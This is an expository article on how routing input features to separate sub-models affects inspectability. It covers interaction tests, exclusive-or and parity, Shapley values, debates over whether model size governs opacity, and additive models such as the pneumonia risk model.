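# How routing input features to sub-models affects whether a machine learning model can be inspected

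## What it means to route features to sub-models and to inspect the result

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. It takes a description of a case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and returns a score or a label. Each variable in the description, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, is a feature. In text, the words can be features.

Feature routing assigns each input feature, or each small group of features, to its own sub-model, a part of the model that computes an output from only the inputs it receives. The model then adds up these outputs. Most neural networks instead mix their features from the start. Every unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the features, and the next layer computes weighted sums of those results, so the network soon has no part that handles only one feature, such as age or blood pressure.

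Statisticians have studied the simplest models of this kind, generalized additive models, since the 1980s. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, write the general form as

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

where x₁ to x_D are the features and β₀ is a constant. Each of the functions f₁ to f_D is a shape function. Plotted, it is a curve showing what one feature contributes to the score at each of its values. A shape function can be a smooth curve, a collection of decision trees or a whole neural network, so an additive model can have a great many parameters. A link function relates the sum to the quantity the model predicts, such as a probability.

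The same form can accommodate groups of features. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) let each term take any set of features and define the model's order as the size of the largest set. At order one, every feature has its own curve. At order two, some terms take a pair of features, and a heatmap can display each one. If a single term can take every feature, any function fits the formula, so calling a model "additive" tells an inspector little unless they also know its order.

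### Interactions and how to test for them

Terms with two or more features are used to capture interactions. Under the definition in *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024), two features interact if the effect of changing one on the output depends on the value of the other. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the example of "not good" in a film review. A model that added one score for each word could get this phrase right by giving "not" a large negative score, but it would then rate "not bad" as worse than "bad".

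A simple calculation detects an interaction between two features. Take two values of the first, a and a′, and two values of the second, b and b′. Hold all other features fixed and compute

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

The first two terms give the effect of moving from a′ to a when the second feature is b. The last two subtract the effect of the same move when the second feature is b′. The result is zero for all values exactly when the two features do not interact, with the other features held fixed. If f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), every g and every h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Conversely, if the result is always zero, then f(a, b) = f(a, b′) + f(a′, b) − f(a′, b′). With a′ and b′ fixed as reference values, the right side is a function of a alone, plus a function of b alone, plus a constant.

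With a = 2, a′ = 1, b = 3 and b′ = 1, the test separates an additive function from a multiplicative one:

| Function | f(2, 3) | f(1, 3) | f(2, 1) | f(1, 1) | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + b² | 15 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 15 − 12 − 7 + 4 = 0 |
| a × b | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 |

In the additive function, raising a from 1 to 2 adds 3 whatever the value of b. In the product, the same change adds 3 when b is 3 but only 1 when b is 1. The b² term is nonlinear, but it is not an interaction because it depends only on b.

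A single zero is weak evidence that two features don't interact. The function max(0, a + b), which is common in neural networks, gives 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0 if both features move between 1 and 2, but 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 if they move between −1 and 1. The result can also depend on the other features. In a × b × c, a and b pass the test at every value when c is zero. A thorough check would therefore repeat the test at every setting of the other features, and even if each has only two possible values, every additional feature doubles the number of settings. The detection method in *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) tests only two settings, the input being explained and a neutral baseline.

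Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. On a logarithmic scale, the four products in the table give log 6 − log 3 − log 2 + log 1 = 0, so the interaction disappears. Additive models that predict a yes-or-no outcome usually add their terms on the log-odds scale, so two features that do not interact in the log-odds can still interact in the probability.

When three or more features interact jointly, every pair among them also interacts. Friedman warns that a model restricted to low-order effects can mislead its readers if the true function has strong higher-order interactions, because the shape of each low-order effect then changes with variables that the plot leaves out.

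### Routing features and routing examples

"Routing" has another meaning in machine learning, which is more common for large models. In example routing, a component called a gate or router chooses which sub-models process each input, and each chosen sub-model may receive every feature. Mixture-of-experts language models work this way, sending each token of text to a few of many parallel sub-networks.

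*Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) has a notation that distinguishes selecting parts of the input from selecting parts of the model. Let x be the input, w the model's weights and Γ an operation that selects a subset. In slightly simplified form, f(Γ(x), w) drops part of the input and keeps all the weights, while f(x, Γ(w)) keeps the whole input and drops blocks of weights. Someone who learns that 2 of 64 sub-models handled an input knows how much of the model was used, but not which features mattered, since both sub-models may have mixed all of them.

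Routing can also be either fixed or learned. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) calls routing fixed if people allocate the modules by hand and learned if training determines the allocation. An additive model with one curve for each feature has fixed feature routing. Some multilingual systems have fixed example routing because their designers decide in advance that, for instance, text in Guaraní goes through the Guaraní module. Mixture-of-experts models learn their example routing. The paper also distinguishes hard routing, which switches sub-models on or off, from soft routing, which runs all of them and weights their outputs. Under soft routing, an inspector can rule out a sub-model as unused only if its weight is zero.

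Learned feature routing can be the same for every input or change with each one, which affects what must be inspected. A procedure can search the training data for pairs of features to model jointly and then fix the list. Zhang and colleagues describe one such procedure, FAST, which adds pairs one at a time according to how much error each removes. The finished model has a single list of terms to read. If a gate instead chooses features for each input, the gate must be inspected too, because it can create an interaction that none of the sub-models contains.

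Suppose two sub-models each receive only a blood measurement b. A gate sends patients over 60 to the first, which returns 2b, and everyone else to the second, which returns b. For ages 70 and 50 and measurements 3 and 1, the outputs are the same four numbers as for the product in the table, and the test gives 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. Age and the measurement therefore interact, even though each sub-model depends only on the measurement.

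### What inspection can mean

Inspectability is the degree to which someone with access to a model can correctly say which inputs produced an output, and how. Inspection includes several tasks, and a model that works well for one can be useless for another.

The most demanding way to inspect a model is to follow its whole computation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton called a model simulatable if a person can use the input and the parameters to work through every step to the prediction in reasonable time. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) gives the example of a stroke-risk model, built from the records of 12,586 patients, that consists of seven if-then statements. Simulatability depends heavily on size, which can mean the size of the whole model or the number of steps in one prediction. A decision tree ten questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, but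 any one prediction passes through only ten. Lipton concluded that no family of models is transparent by nature, and that a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Lipton's other term, decomposability, requires only that each input, parameter and calculation make sense by itself. A linear model with 10,000 features is too long to simulate, but a reader can look up the weight on any one of them. An exclusive-or rule on two features is easy to simulate but not decomposable, because the effect of each feature depends on the other. Decomposability also requires inputs that people understand, which rules out some models with heavily engineered features, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*.

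When features depend on each other, an additive model's curve for a feature accurately shows what the model computes but is a poor guide to what the feature does in the world. If two features in the data are exact copies of each other, the model can shift any amount of effect from one curve to the other without changing its predictions on such data. Zhang and colleagues show that milder dependence causes similar problems.

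Someone affected by a single decision may want to know which features were enough to produce it. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, define a sufficient reason as a set of features which, held at their actual values, guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. Suppose a lender approves anyone with either a steady income or a guarantor. For an applicant with a steady income and no guarantor, the income alone is sufficient. If the lender required both, an approved applicant's smallest sufficient set would contain both. The full set of features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small one. Refaeli and colleagues require the guarantee to hold only within a chosen distance of the actual input, a weaker condition that can allow smaller sets. An algorithm can find a sufficient set without anyone understanding the model, in which case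 the difficulty is measured in computing time.

Finally, an inspector who finds a fault may want to correct it without changing the rest of the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for editing the curves of additive models. A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from a hospital with 26,564 young patients. The temperature curve showed a peak in risk near 96°F, higher than the risk at 95°F, and the peak had no physiological explanation. The physician replaced it with a straight line between 95 and 96.5°F and left every other curve unchanged. The edit still changes the score of every child in that temperature range, and those children may differ from the rest in age or symptoms, so the tool also displays whom an edit affects.

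### Two hypotheses

A common view is that a model's inspectability depends on its size. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) defines size so that a smaller model is easier to interpret. Size can be the depth of a tree, the number of rules or the number of non-zero terms. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, describes a similar belief as the standard assumption in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable components.

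The rival hypothesis is that inspectability depends on which features a model combines in the same sub-model, and how many at a time. If so, a model with a million parameters spread over forty separate curves, one per feature, should be easier to inspect than a network with a few hundred parameters that mixes the same forty features. Sokol and Vogt (2023) come close to this position in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, arguing that models whose parts people can handle independently may, with certain caveats, remain interpretable however complex they become.

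The size hypothesis would be weaker if a larger model were easier to inspect than a smaller one that does the same task about as well, or if a large model allowed a form of inspection that a tiny one did not. The combination hypothesis would be weaker if two models routed their features in the same way, with the same interaction order, and people or algorithms were still markedly worse at inspecting the one with more terms or parameters. It would also be weaker if a model that mixes all its features were as easy to inspect as an additive one.

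Some of the disputed claims are true by definition. Nobody can simulate a model that is too long to read, so simulatability must depend on size, and an additive model has separable parts by construction. The informative tests are those whose results the definitions don't determine, such as whether people who look at the curves answer questions about the model correctly, or how long an algorithm takes to find a small sufficient explanation.

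Existing results show how hard it is to vary one factor at a time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies ensembles, which pool the outputs of many models, for example by majority vote. It proves that several kinds of explanation remain intractable to compute even if every member has a small constant size, and attributes this to the pooling. But the number of members can still grow, so the proof does not hold total size constant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved as training compute rose across three orders of magnitude. This is some evidence against the size hypothesis, although the models were designed for interpretability from the outset, and compute is not the same as parameter count.

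Venkatesh compared two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, by removing attention heads, the components that carry information between words, until performance on a task had fallen by 80 per cent. On a task of copying a repeated pattern, this took 6 removals in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 22 in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion. If having fewer critical components makes a model easier to inspect, the larger model was easier to inspect. Venkatesh attributes the difference to a design in which groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share part of their computation. But removing a shared part disables several heads together, which may explain some of the gap. Neither design reserves particular words for particular heads, so the result is not evidence for or against feature routing. The two families also differ in training data and recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating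 the cause would take matched models trained with and without the sharing.

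## Exclusive-or: a small rule that feature-by-feature inspection misses

The exclusive-or rule takes two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has only four possible inputs, but its interaction test result is f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) − f(1, 0) + f(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the largest magnitude possible when outputs lie between 0 and 1. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and subtracts 1 when x₂ is 1. Suppose the two features are independent and each equals 1 half the time, so the four inputs are equally likely.

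### One feature at a time

A partial-dependence plot is a standard way to look at a model one feature at a time. To draw the plot for x₁, an inspector sets x₁ to a chosen value in every case, leaves the other features alone and averages the model's outputs. For exclusive-or, the two averages are

- at x₁ = 0: ½ f(0, 0) + ½ f(0, 1) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5
- at x₁ = 1: ½ f(1, 0) + ½ f(1, 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

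The plot is a flat line at 0.5, and so is the plot for x₂. A feature that the model ignored would also give a flat line. An inspector relying on these plots would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they determine the output completely.

The averaging hides the effect. Individual conditional expectation curves, which Sokol and Vogt describe as truthful to the model, show a separate line for each case instead of an average. For exclusive-or, half of the lines rise from 0 to 1 and half fall from 1 to 0, so the inspector can see that x₁ matters and that something else decides the direction. Colouring the lines by x₂ shows that x₂ decides it.

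The line is also flat only when x₂ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If x₂ is 1 in 80 per cent of cases, the partial-dependence plot for x₁ falls from 0.8 to 0.2. This is correct as an average, but it suggests that x₁ lowers the output, even though x₁ raises it in the other 20 per cent of cases.

An additive model with one curve per feature also misses exclusive-or. Its predictions p must satisfy p(0, 0) + p(1, 1) = p(1, 0) + p(0, 1), because both sides contain the same curve values. For exclusive-or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2. If the features are independent and evenly split, the additive model with the lowest mean squared error predicts 0.5 for every input. If each feature is recoded as s = 1 when x is 0 and s = −1 when x is 1, exclusive-or equals 0.5 − 0.5 × s₁s₂. The product s₁s₂ averages zero and has no correlation with s₁ or s₂, so neither curve can predict any part of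 it. The remaining error is 0.25, the same as for a model that ignores its inputs.

Taking logarithms removes the interaction from a product of two positive features, but no increasing transformation of the output removes it from exclusive-or, because the two low outputs will always have a smaller sum than the two high ones. An additive score with a cut-off can classify three of the four inputs correctly. For example, "output 1 if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1" fails only at (1, 1). No such rule can classify all four, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both have to reach the cut-off while (0, 0) and (1, 1) both fell below it, and an additive score gives the two pairs the same total.

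Sending both features to the same sub-model solves this problem. An additive model of order two can represent the whole rule in one pair term, and a four-cell heatmap shows it exactly.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Applied to a model, they divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. SHAP, a popular explanation method, is based on them. Let v(J) be the average output when the features in a set J keep their actual values and the others vary as they do in the data. In the form given by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the Shapley value of feature j in a model with d features is

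Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

where the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j, and |J| is the number of features in J. The weights have a simple interpretation. Reveal the features one at a time in a random order, and record how far the average output moves when feature j's turn comes. The Shapley value is the expected size of that move, with its sign.

With two features, x₁ comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so

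Φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

For exclusive-or, v(∅) is 0.5. Revealing one feature leaves the average at 0.5, as the flat plots show, and revealing both gives the actual output. At the input (1, 0), where the output is 1,

Φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = +0.25.

At (1, 1), where the output is 0,

Φ₁ = ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (0 − 0.5) = −0.25.

The same calculation for the other inputs and for x₂ completes the table.

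| x₁ | x₂ | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The value x₁ = 1 gets positive credit in one case and negative in another. Both figures are correct, but a person who saw only the explanation for (1, 0) could easily mistake x₁ = 1 for a general reason for a high output.

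Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, trace this to how Shapley values treat interactions. Any function can be written as the sum of a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair of features, and so on. They show that a feature's Shapley value is its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so it gets half of each pair term and a third of each three-way term. In exclusive-or, the one-feature terms are zero and the pair term is +0.5 or −0.5, so each feature's Shapley value is +0.25 or −0.25.

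A Shapley value therefore can't show whether a feature acted alone or through an interaction. The additive model g = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ has no interactions, but at (1, 0) it outputs 1 and both features get a Shapley value of +0.25, just as in exclusive-or. Someone who saw only the prediction and the explanation at (1, 0) could not tell the two models apart, even though at (0, 1) g outputs 0 and exclusive-or outputs 1.

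If the inspector already knows that a model is additive with one curve per feature, the ambiguity disappears. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that SHAP then recovers the curves exactly, even if the features depend on each other in the data, as long as it averages over the other features independently of the one being explained. When they trained such a model on travel data and ran the standard SHAP software on it, the estimates lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. They also define a family of explanations that give credit to groups of features as well as to single ones. These recover an additive model of any order if the groups can be as large as the model's largest interaction, so groups of two are enough for exclusive-or.

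### Parity: the same rule with more features

Parity extends exclusive-or to n binary features, outputting 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even knowing all but one of them doesn't help predict the output, which is the main reason parity is hard to inspect.

Partial-dependence plots are flat for every group of fewer than n features, so an additive model of order n − 1 does no better than the constant 0.5. FAST, which adds pairs of features according to how much error each removes, would find the pair in two-feature exclusive-or, but with three or more features no pair removes any error. Half of the individual curves still rise and half fall, but colouring them by any one other feature no longer separates the rising curves from the falling ones.

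In the random-order interpretation of Shapley values, the average output stays at 0.5 until the last feature moves it up or down by 0.5. Each feature comes last in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is +0.5/n or −0.5/n, with the same sign for all features. With 20 features, the explanation is a chart of 20 equal bars of height 0.025.

A sufficient explanation must include both features for exclusive-or and all 20 for 20-feature parity, at every input, because changing any feature left free would change the output. More computing time would not help a search for a smaller set, because none exists. Weakening the guarantee does not help either. An anchor is a rule that covers the case being explained, and its precision is the share of covered cases that get the same prediction. For 20-feature parity, a rule that fixes 19 of the 20 features has a precision of 50 per cent, which is no better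 than chance.

Counterfactual explanations, which give the closest input with a different output, work somewhat better. Changing any one of the 20 features reverses the output, so there are 20 equally close counterfactuals. Seeing only one would wrongly suggest that the changed feature is special, but the full list shows that every feature matters.

The size of a model that computes parity depends heavily on its form. If a decision tree reached a leaf without testing every feature, half the inputs at that leaf would have odd parity and half even, so the leaf would get half of them wrong. Every path must therefore test all n features, and each of the 2ⁿ inputs needs its own leaf. For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 leaves.

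A small neural network computes the same function. Let s be the number of features that equal 1. One layer of 20 units computes max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 19), and the output adds them with weights 1, −2, 2, −2 and so on. If three features are 1, the result is 3 − 2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 1. Each unit has 20 weights and a constant, and so does the output, so the network has 441 parameters.

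A chain of 19 exclusive-or steps also computes the parity of 20 features. The first step takes x₁ and x₂, the second takes the result and x₃, and so on. A person can do this with a pencil by noting after each feature whether the count so far is odd or even. Each step receives only two values, but the whole chain has interaction order 20 because each result feeds into the next step instead of being added to the others. A person can still follow the computation, even though the high interaction order means that parity cannot be read as a sum of small terms.

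Interactions among many features are also harder to measure when the inspector has to estimate them from samples. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a checkerboard function, a version of parity for continuous features. When the pattern involved three features, their method measured the interaction precisely if it had enough samples. When it involved seven, the method reliably detected an interaction but would have needed prohibitively many samples to measure it precisely; they tried up to a million. With too few samples, the estimates showed nonexistent effects from smaller groups of features.

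### General limits on feature attribution

Exclusive-or is a single, arguably contrived example, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a broader result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the gap between the prediction and a baseline, as +0.25 and +0.25 add up to 1 − 0.5. Linearity means, roughly, that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline to the input. The theorem shows that such a method can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score.

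The theorem assumes that the features are continuous and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. A flexible model can behave in many ways on inputs close to the applicant's and compensate on inputs farther away, so that the attributions stay the same. The theorem does not directly cover exclusive-or on binary features, which are not continuous, and it does not cover linear models, which are not flexible enough. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average, so an inspector who knows that distance can calculate the weight.

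Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what to learn about the model, then querying it directly and repeatedly. For parity, two queries show whether changing a given feature changes the output for a given input, but establishing the whole rule by queries alone would require testing all 1,048,576 inputs.

Günther and colleagues ask what an explanation adds to the prediction itself. Suppose a user knows only that a model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. Learning one prediction rules out every model in the class that disagrees with it. They call an explanation informative if it rules out enough of the remaining models that, for some random samples of other cases, the models left can label the sample in fewer ways. They prove that SHAP and anchors are uninformative on the class of all decision trees but become informative once the trees have a small enough maximum depth.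 Gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature, are uninformative on differentiable functions in general but informative on those with low gradients and curvature. Asking for a larger but finite number of explanations does not overcome the negative results.

This supports the view that explanations of single predictions work only on functions that are already simple, but it does not establish what makes a function simple. A tree of depth k combines at most k features on any path and has at most 2ᵏ leaves, so limiting its depth limits both the interaction order and the size of the tree.

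### Søgaard's case for size

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) argues that size makes models hard to inspect. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. To find the cause, he takes a model that everyone considers transparent, such as a small decision tree, and adds one property at a time. If the model becomes opaque, the added property is sufficient for opacity.

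He tests five properties of neural networks: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, the use of internal variables with no assigned meaning, and training on small batches of data in a particular order. Only size passes the test for inference-opacity. The order of training matters for explaining how the training data produced the parameters, which is a different question.

One of Søgaard's transparent models is a tree that sorts objects by colour and shape. It outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. If x₁ = 1 means red and x₂ = 1 means box, this is exclusive-or. With equal numbers of each kind of object, the partial-dependence plots for colour and shape are both flat, and no additive model with a separate curve for each feature predicts the output better than a constant. Inspecting one feature at a time therefore does not reveal the rule. The tree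 is still a good example of a nonlinear model that is not opaque. Søgaard is right that it is easy to understand, because a reader takes in both features together.

His other examples of harmless nonlinearity mostly involve a single quantity. He compares a common neural network unit, which is linear above a threshold, to a simple tax system, and shows that two such units in a row reduce to three cases a reader can work out by hand. These functions have only one input, so they contain no interactions. Interaction between many features is not one of the test's five properties.

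To show that size is sufficient, Søgaard uses Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. On the log-odds scale, it is an additive model of order one. If the model had a million or a billion parameters, he argues, going through the features one by one would not be enough, because many problems have no solution that relies on only a few features. A positive film review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. A reader can still accept that eight words outweighed four. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter exceeds what short-term memory can hold, and the reader can no longer grasp the reason for the decision.

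The example shows that a large additive model can lack a short reason for its predictions. But an inspector can still look up exactly how much each word counted, rank the words, and add up the contributions to check the result. In Lipton's terms, the million-parameter classifier is decomposable but not simulatable. Søgaard's definition concerns why the model gives its output "in general", which favours the more demanding standard.

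These cases lead Søgaard to what he calls a bold empirical hypothesis that no small models are inference-opaque. His evidence is that he found no counterexample in the literature, and he acknowledges that he has not proved that size is the only sufficient cause.

### Zerilli's distinction between intelligible and fathomable models

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes two standards that are conflated in the Naive Bayes example. A model is fathomable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which is close to Lipton's simulatability. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it, even if not all at once. Zerilli holds that a model must be linear and have few dimensions to be fathomable, but that a linear model is intelligible however many dimensions it has. On this view, the million-parameter Naive Bayes classifier is intelligible but not fathomable, and deep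 networks are neither.

Søgaard objects that linearity is the wrong criterion for intelligibility. A small Naive Bayes model becomes nonlinear if we add a rule that returns "confident" when the predicted probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. Zerilli's criterion would then class the model as unintelligible, yet it is still easy to understand. The colour-and-shape tree is another counterexample. Zerilli's own classification also fits the criterion poorly, since he counts random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible even though both are nonlinear.

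The objection rules out linearity as a criterion for intelligibility, but Zerilli's account offers a better one. He attributes the opacity of neural networks partly to the practical impossibility of disentangling "multiple input interactions". By that reasoning, a model would be intelligible if each of its parts combined only a few features. The colour-and-shape tree would qualify because it combines only two, and a large Naive Bayes classifier would qualify because it treats each feature separately.

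Søgaard's second objection is that neural networks can generally be translated into decision trees. If networks are always unintelligible, then so are the equivalent trees, and he thinks only size can resolve this paradox. For parity, the 441-parameter network becomes a tree with at least 1,048,576 leaves, so the two models compute the same function but are not equally easy to inspect. This fits Søgaard's view that size matters, but it also means that size depends on how a function is represented and is not fixed by the function itself.

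### Which kind of size?

Whether 20-feature parity refutes Søgaard depends on what "small" means, and he uses "size" in several ways. He first defines it as the number of parameters. In his film-review example, the number of words that matter to one prediction grows instead. Later he treats a high number of input dimensions as a form of size, and in a footnote he says that depth makes networks more complex by adding interactions. The models discussed so far rank differently on each measure.

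| Model | Parameters or leaves | Features | Short description? | Interaction order | What one feature's curve shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-and-shape tree | 4 leaves | 2 | Yes | 2 | Nothing |
| 20-feature parity, as a network | 441 parameters | 20 | Yes | 20 | Nothing |
| 20-feature parity, as a tree | 1,048,576 leaves | 20 | Yes | 20 | Nothing |
| Large Naive Bayes classifier | 1,000,000 parameters | Hundreds of thousands | Usually not | 1 | The feature's whole contribution to the log-odds |

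Measured by parameters, the parity network is small, so it would refute the hypothesis if it were opaque. But with the weights given above, an expert would notice that every unit receives the same sum and that the output weights alternate in sign, and could work out that the network checks whether the count is odd. Parity is therefore not the counterexample that Søgaard failed to find. It does refute the claim that having few parameters makes a model easy to inspect one feature at a time, which is easier to do with the million-parameter classifier.

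If size means the number of features that a model combines, 20-feature parity is large, well above the seven or so items that people can hold in working memory. But under that definition, Søgaard's position comes close to the rival hypothesis that inspectability depends on how many features a sub-model mixes. He considers internal variables understandable as long as they combine few enough inputs.

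Measuring size by length of description fits his examples best. Parity can be described in one sentence and is easy to understand, while a classifier with a million unrelated weights has no short description. But an inspector can't measure description length by looking at the model. Someone given the tree with 1,048,576 leaves and no explanation would first have to discover the one-sentence description, which is most of the work of inspection.

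A high interaction order does not always make a model hard to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg measured a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by a vote among the most similar training cases, and found very high degrees of interaction. A person can still explain each prediction by showing the cases that voted. This does not show which features mattered, but it is enough for some purposes.

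The most direct test of Søgaard's hypothesis comes from very small trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or perfectly. The network has about 25 parameters, few enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation of its internal workings.

The researchers tried two strategies from mechanistic interpretability. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour, and then interpreted the circuit's units as logic gates. Many circuits reproduced exclusive-or without error, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. In the second, they started with an algorithm and looked for units that matched its intermediate steps, so that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the matching units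 had the same effect on the output. They tested only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

On this evidence, even a network with about 25 parameters can be opaque if inspecting it means identifying the one algorithm it runs, although Méloux and colleagues question whether an explanation needs to be unique. The same network is transparent if inspecting it means saying which output follows from each input, because a four-row table covers every case. For 20 features, the table would have as many rows as the decision tree has leaves.

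## The pneumonia risk model: one curve for each feature

Single-feature curves capture most of the information that predicts which pneumonia patients will die, whereas they capture nothing about exclusive-or. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. The model uses 46 features, including age, temperature, blood tests and chest X-ray findings, to estimate a patient's probability of death, so that a hospital can admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

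The data came from a mid-1990s project that had compared several kinds of model. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor.) The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

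The researchers' worry began with a less accurate model that learned if-then rules. One of its rules predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. But a hospital that relied on the rule might send asthmatic patients home, without the care that had protected them.

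The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not find out which other patterns of this kind the networks contained. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

### Fitting the curves

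The 2015 model adds 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, developed the method for fitting such models. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released a fast implementation, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Both use gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small corrections. In outline, an EBM fits its curves like this:

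1. Sort the values of each continuous feature into bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Lou and colleagues used 256 bins.
2. Start with a constant prediction and compute the residuals, the differences between the actual outcomes and the predictions.
3. Fit a very small decision tree to the residuals using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to the model, such as 1 per cent.
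4. Recompute the residuals and do the same with the next feature. After the last feature, start again with the first, and continue until accuracy on held-out cases stops improving.
5. Add up all the trees for each feature. The total is that feature's shape function, which the model stores as a table with one value for each bin.

A thousand trees that split only on age add up to a function of age alone, which can be stored as a table. To make a prediction, the model looks up one value in each feature's table and adds the values.

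Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the training data and averaged the results. They used the spread across the 100 versions as rough error bars for each curve. They also shifted every curve so that its average over the training patients was zero, which means that removing a curve leaves the average risk score unchanged.

### Choosing the pairs

The 46 features form 1,035 pairs. The method ranks them with FAST, which looks for patterns in the residuals left by the single-feature curves. For each pair, FAST cuts the range of each feature in two, which divides the patients into four groups. It then uses the average residual in each group as the prediction for every patient in that group. If S is the sum of the residuals in a group and n is the number of patients in it, this reduces the squared error by the total of S²/n over the four groups.

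Suppose each group has 100 patients and the residuals sum to +20, −20, −20 and +20. The reduction is 4 × 400/100 = 16. If the residuals in every group sum to zero, the reduction is zero and these cuts provide no evidence of an interaction. FAST tries every combination of cuts and scores the pair by the best one. It keeps running totals, so it does not have to go through the patients again for each combination.

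The second stage of fitting holds the single-feature curves fixed and fits the highest-ranked pairs to the residuals. Caruana and colleagues chose the number of pairs by cross-validation, which tests each choice on data left out of the fitting. The 10 pairs raised the AUC only from 0.854 to 0.858.

Lou and colleagues tested FAST on 10,000 artificial cases with 11 true interactions. It ranked ten of them at the top but placed the eleventh below a false one. Fitting the additive model took several seconds, and ranking all the pairs then took less than a second. The slowest rival method took almost a week. FAST was much less reliable when there were many features. With 100 features, which make 4,950 pairs, it needed about a million cases to rank the true interactions well.

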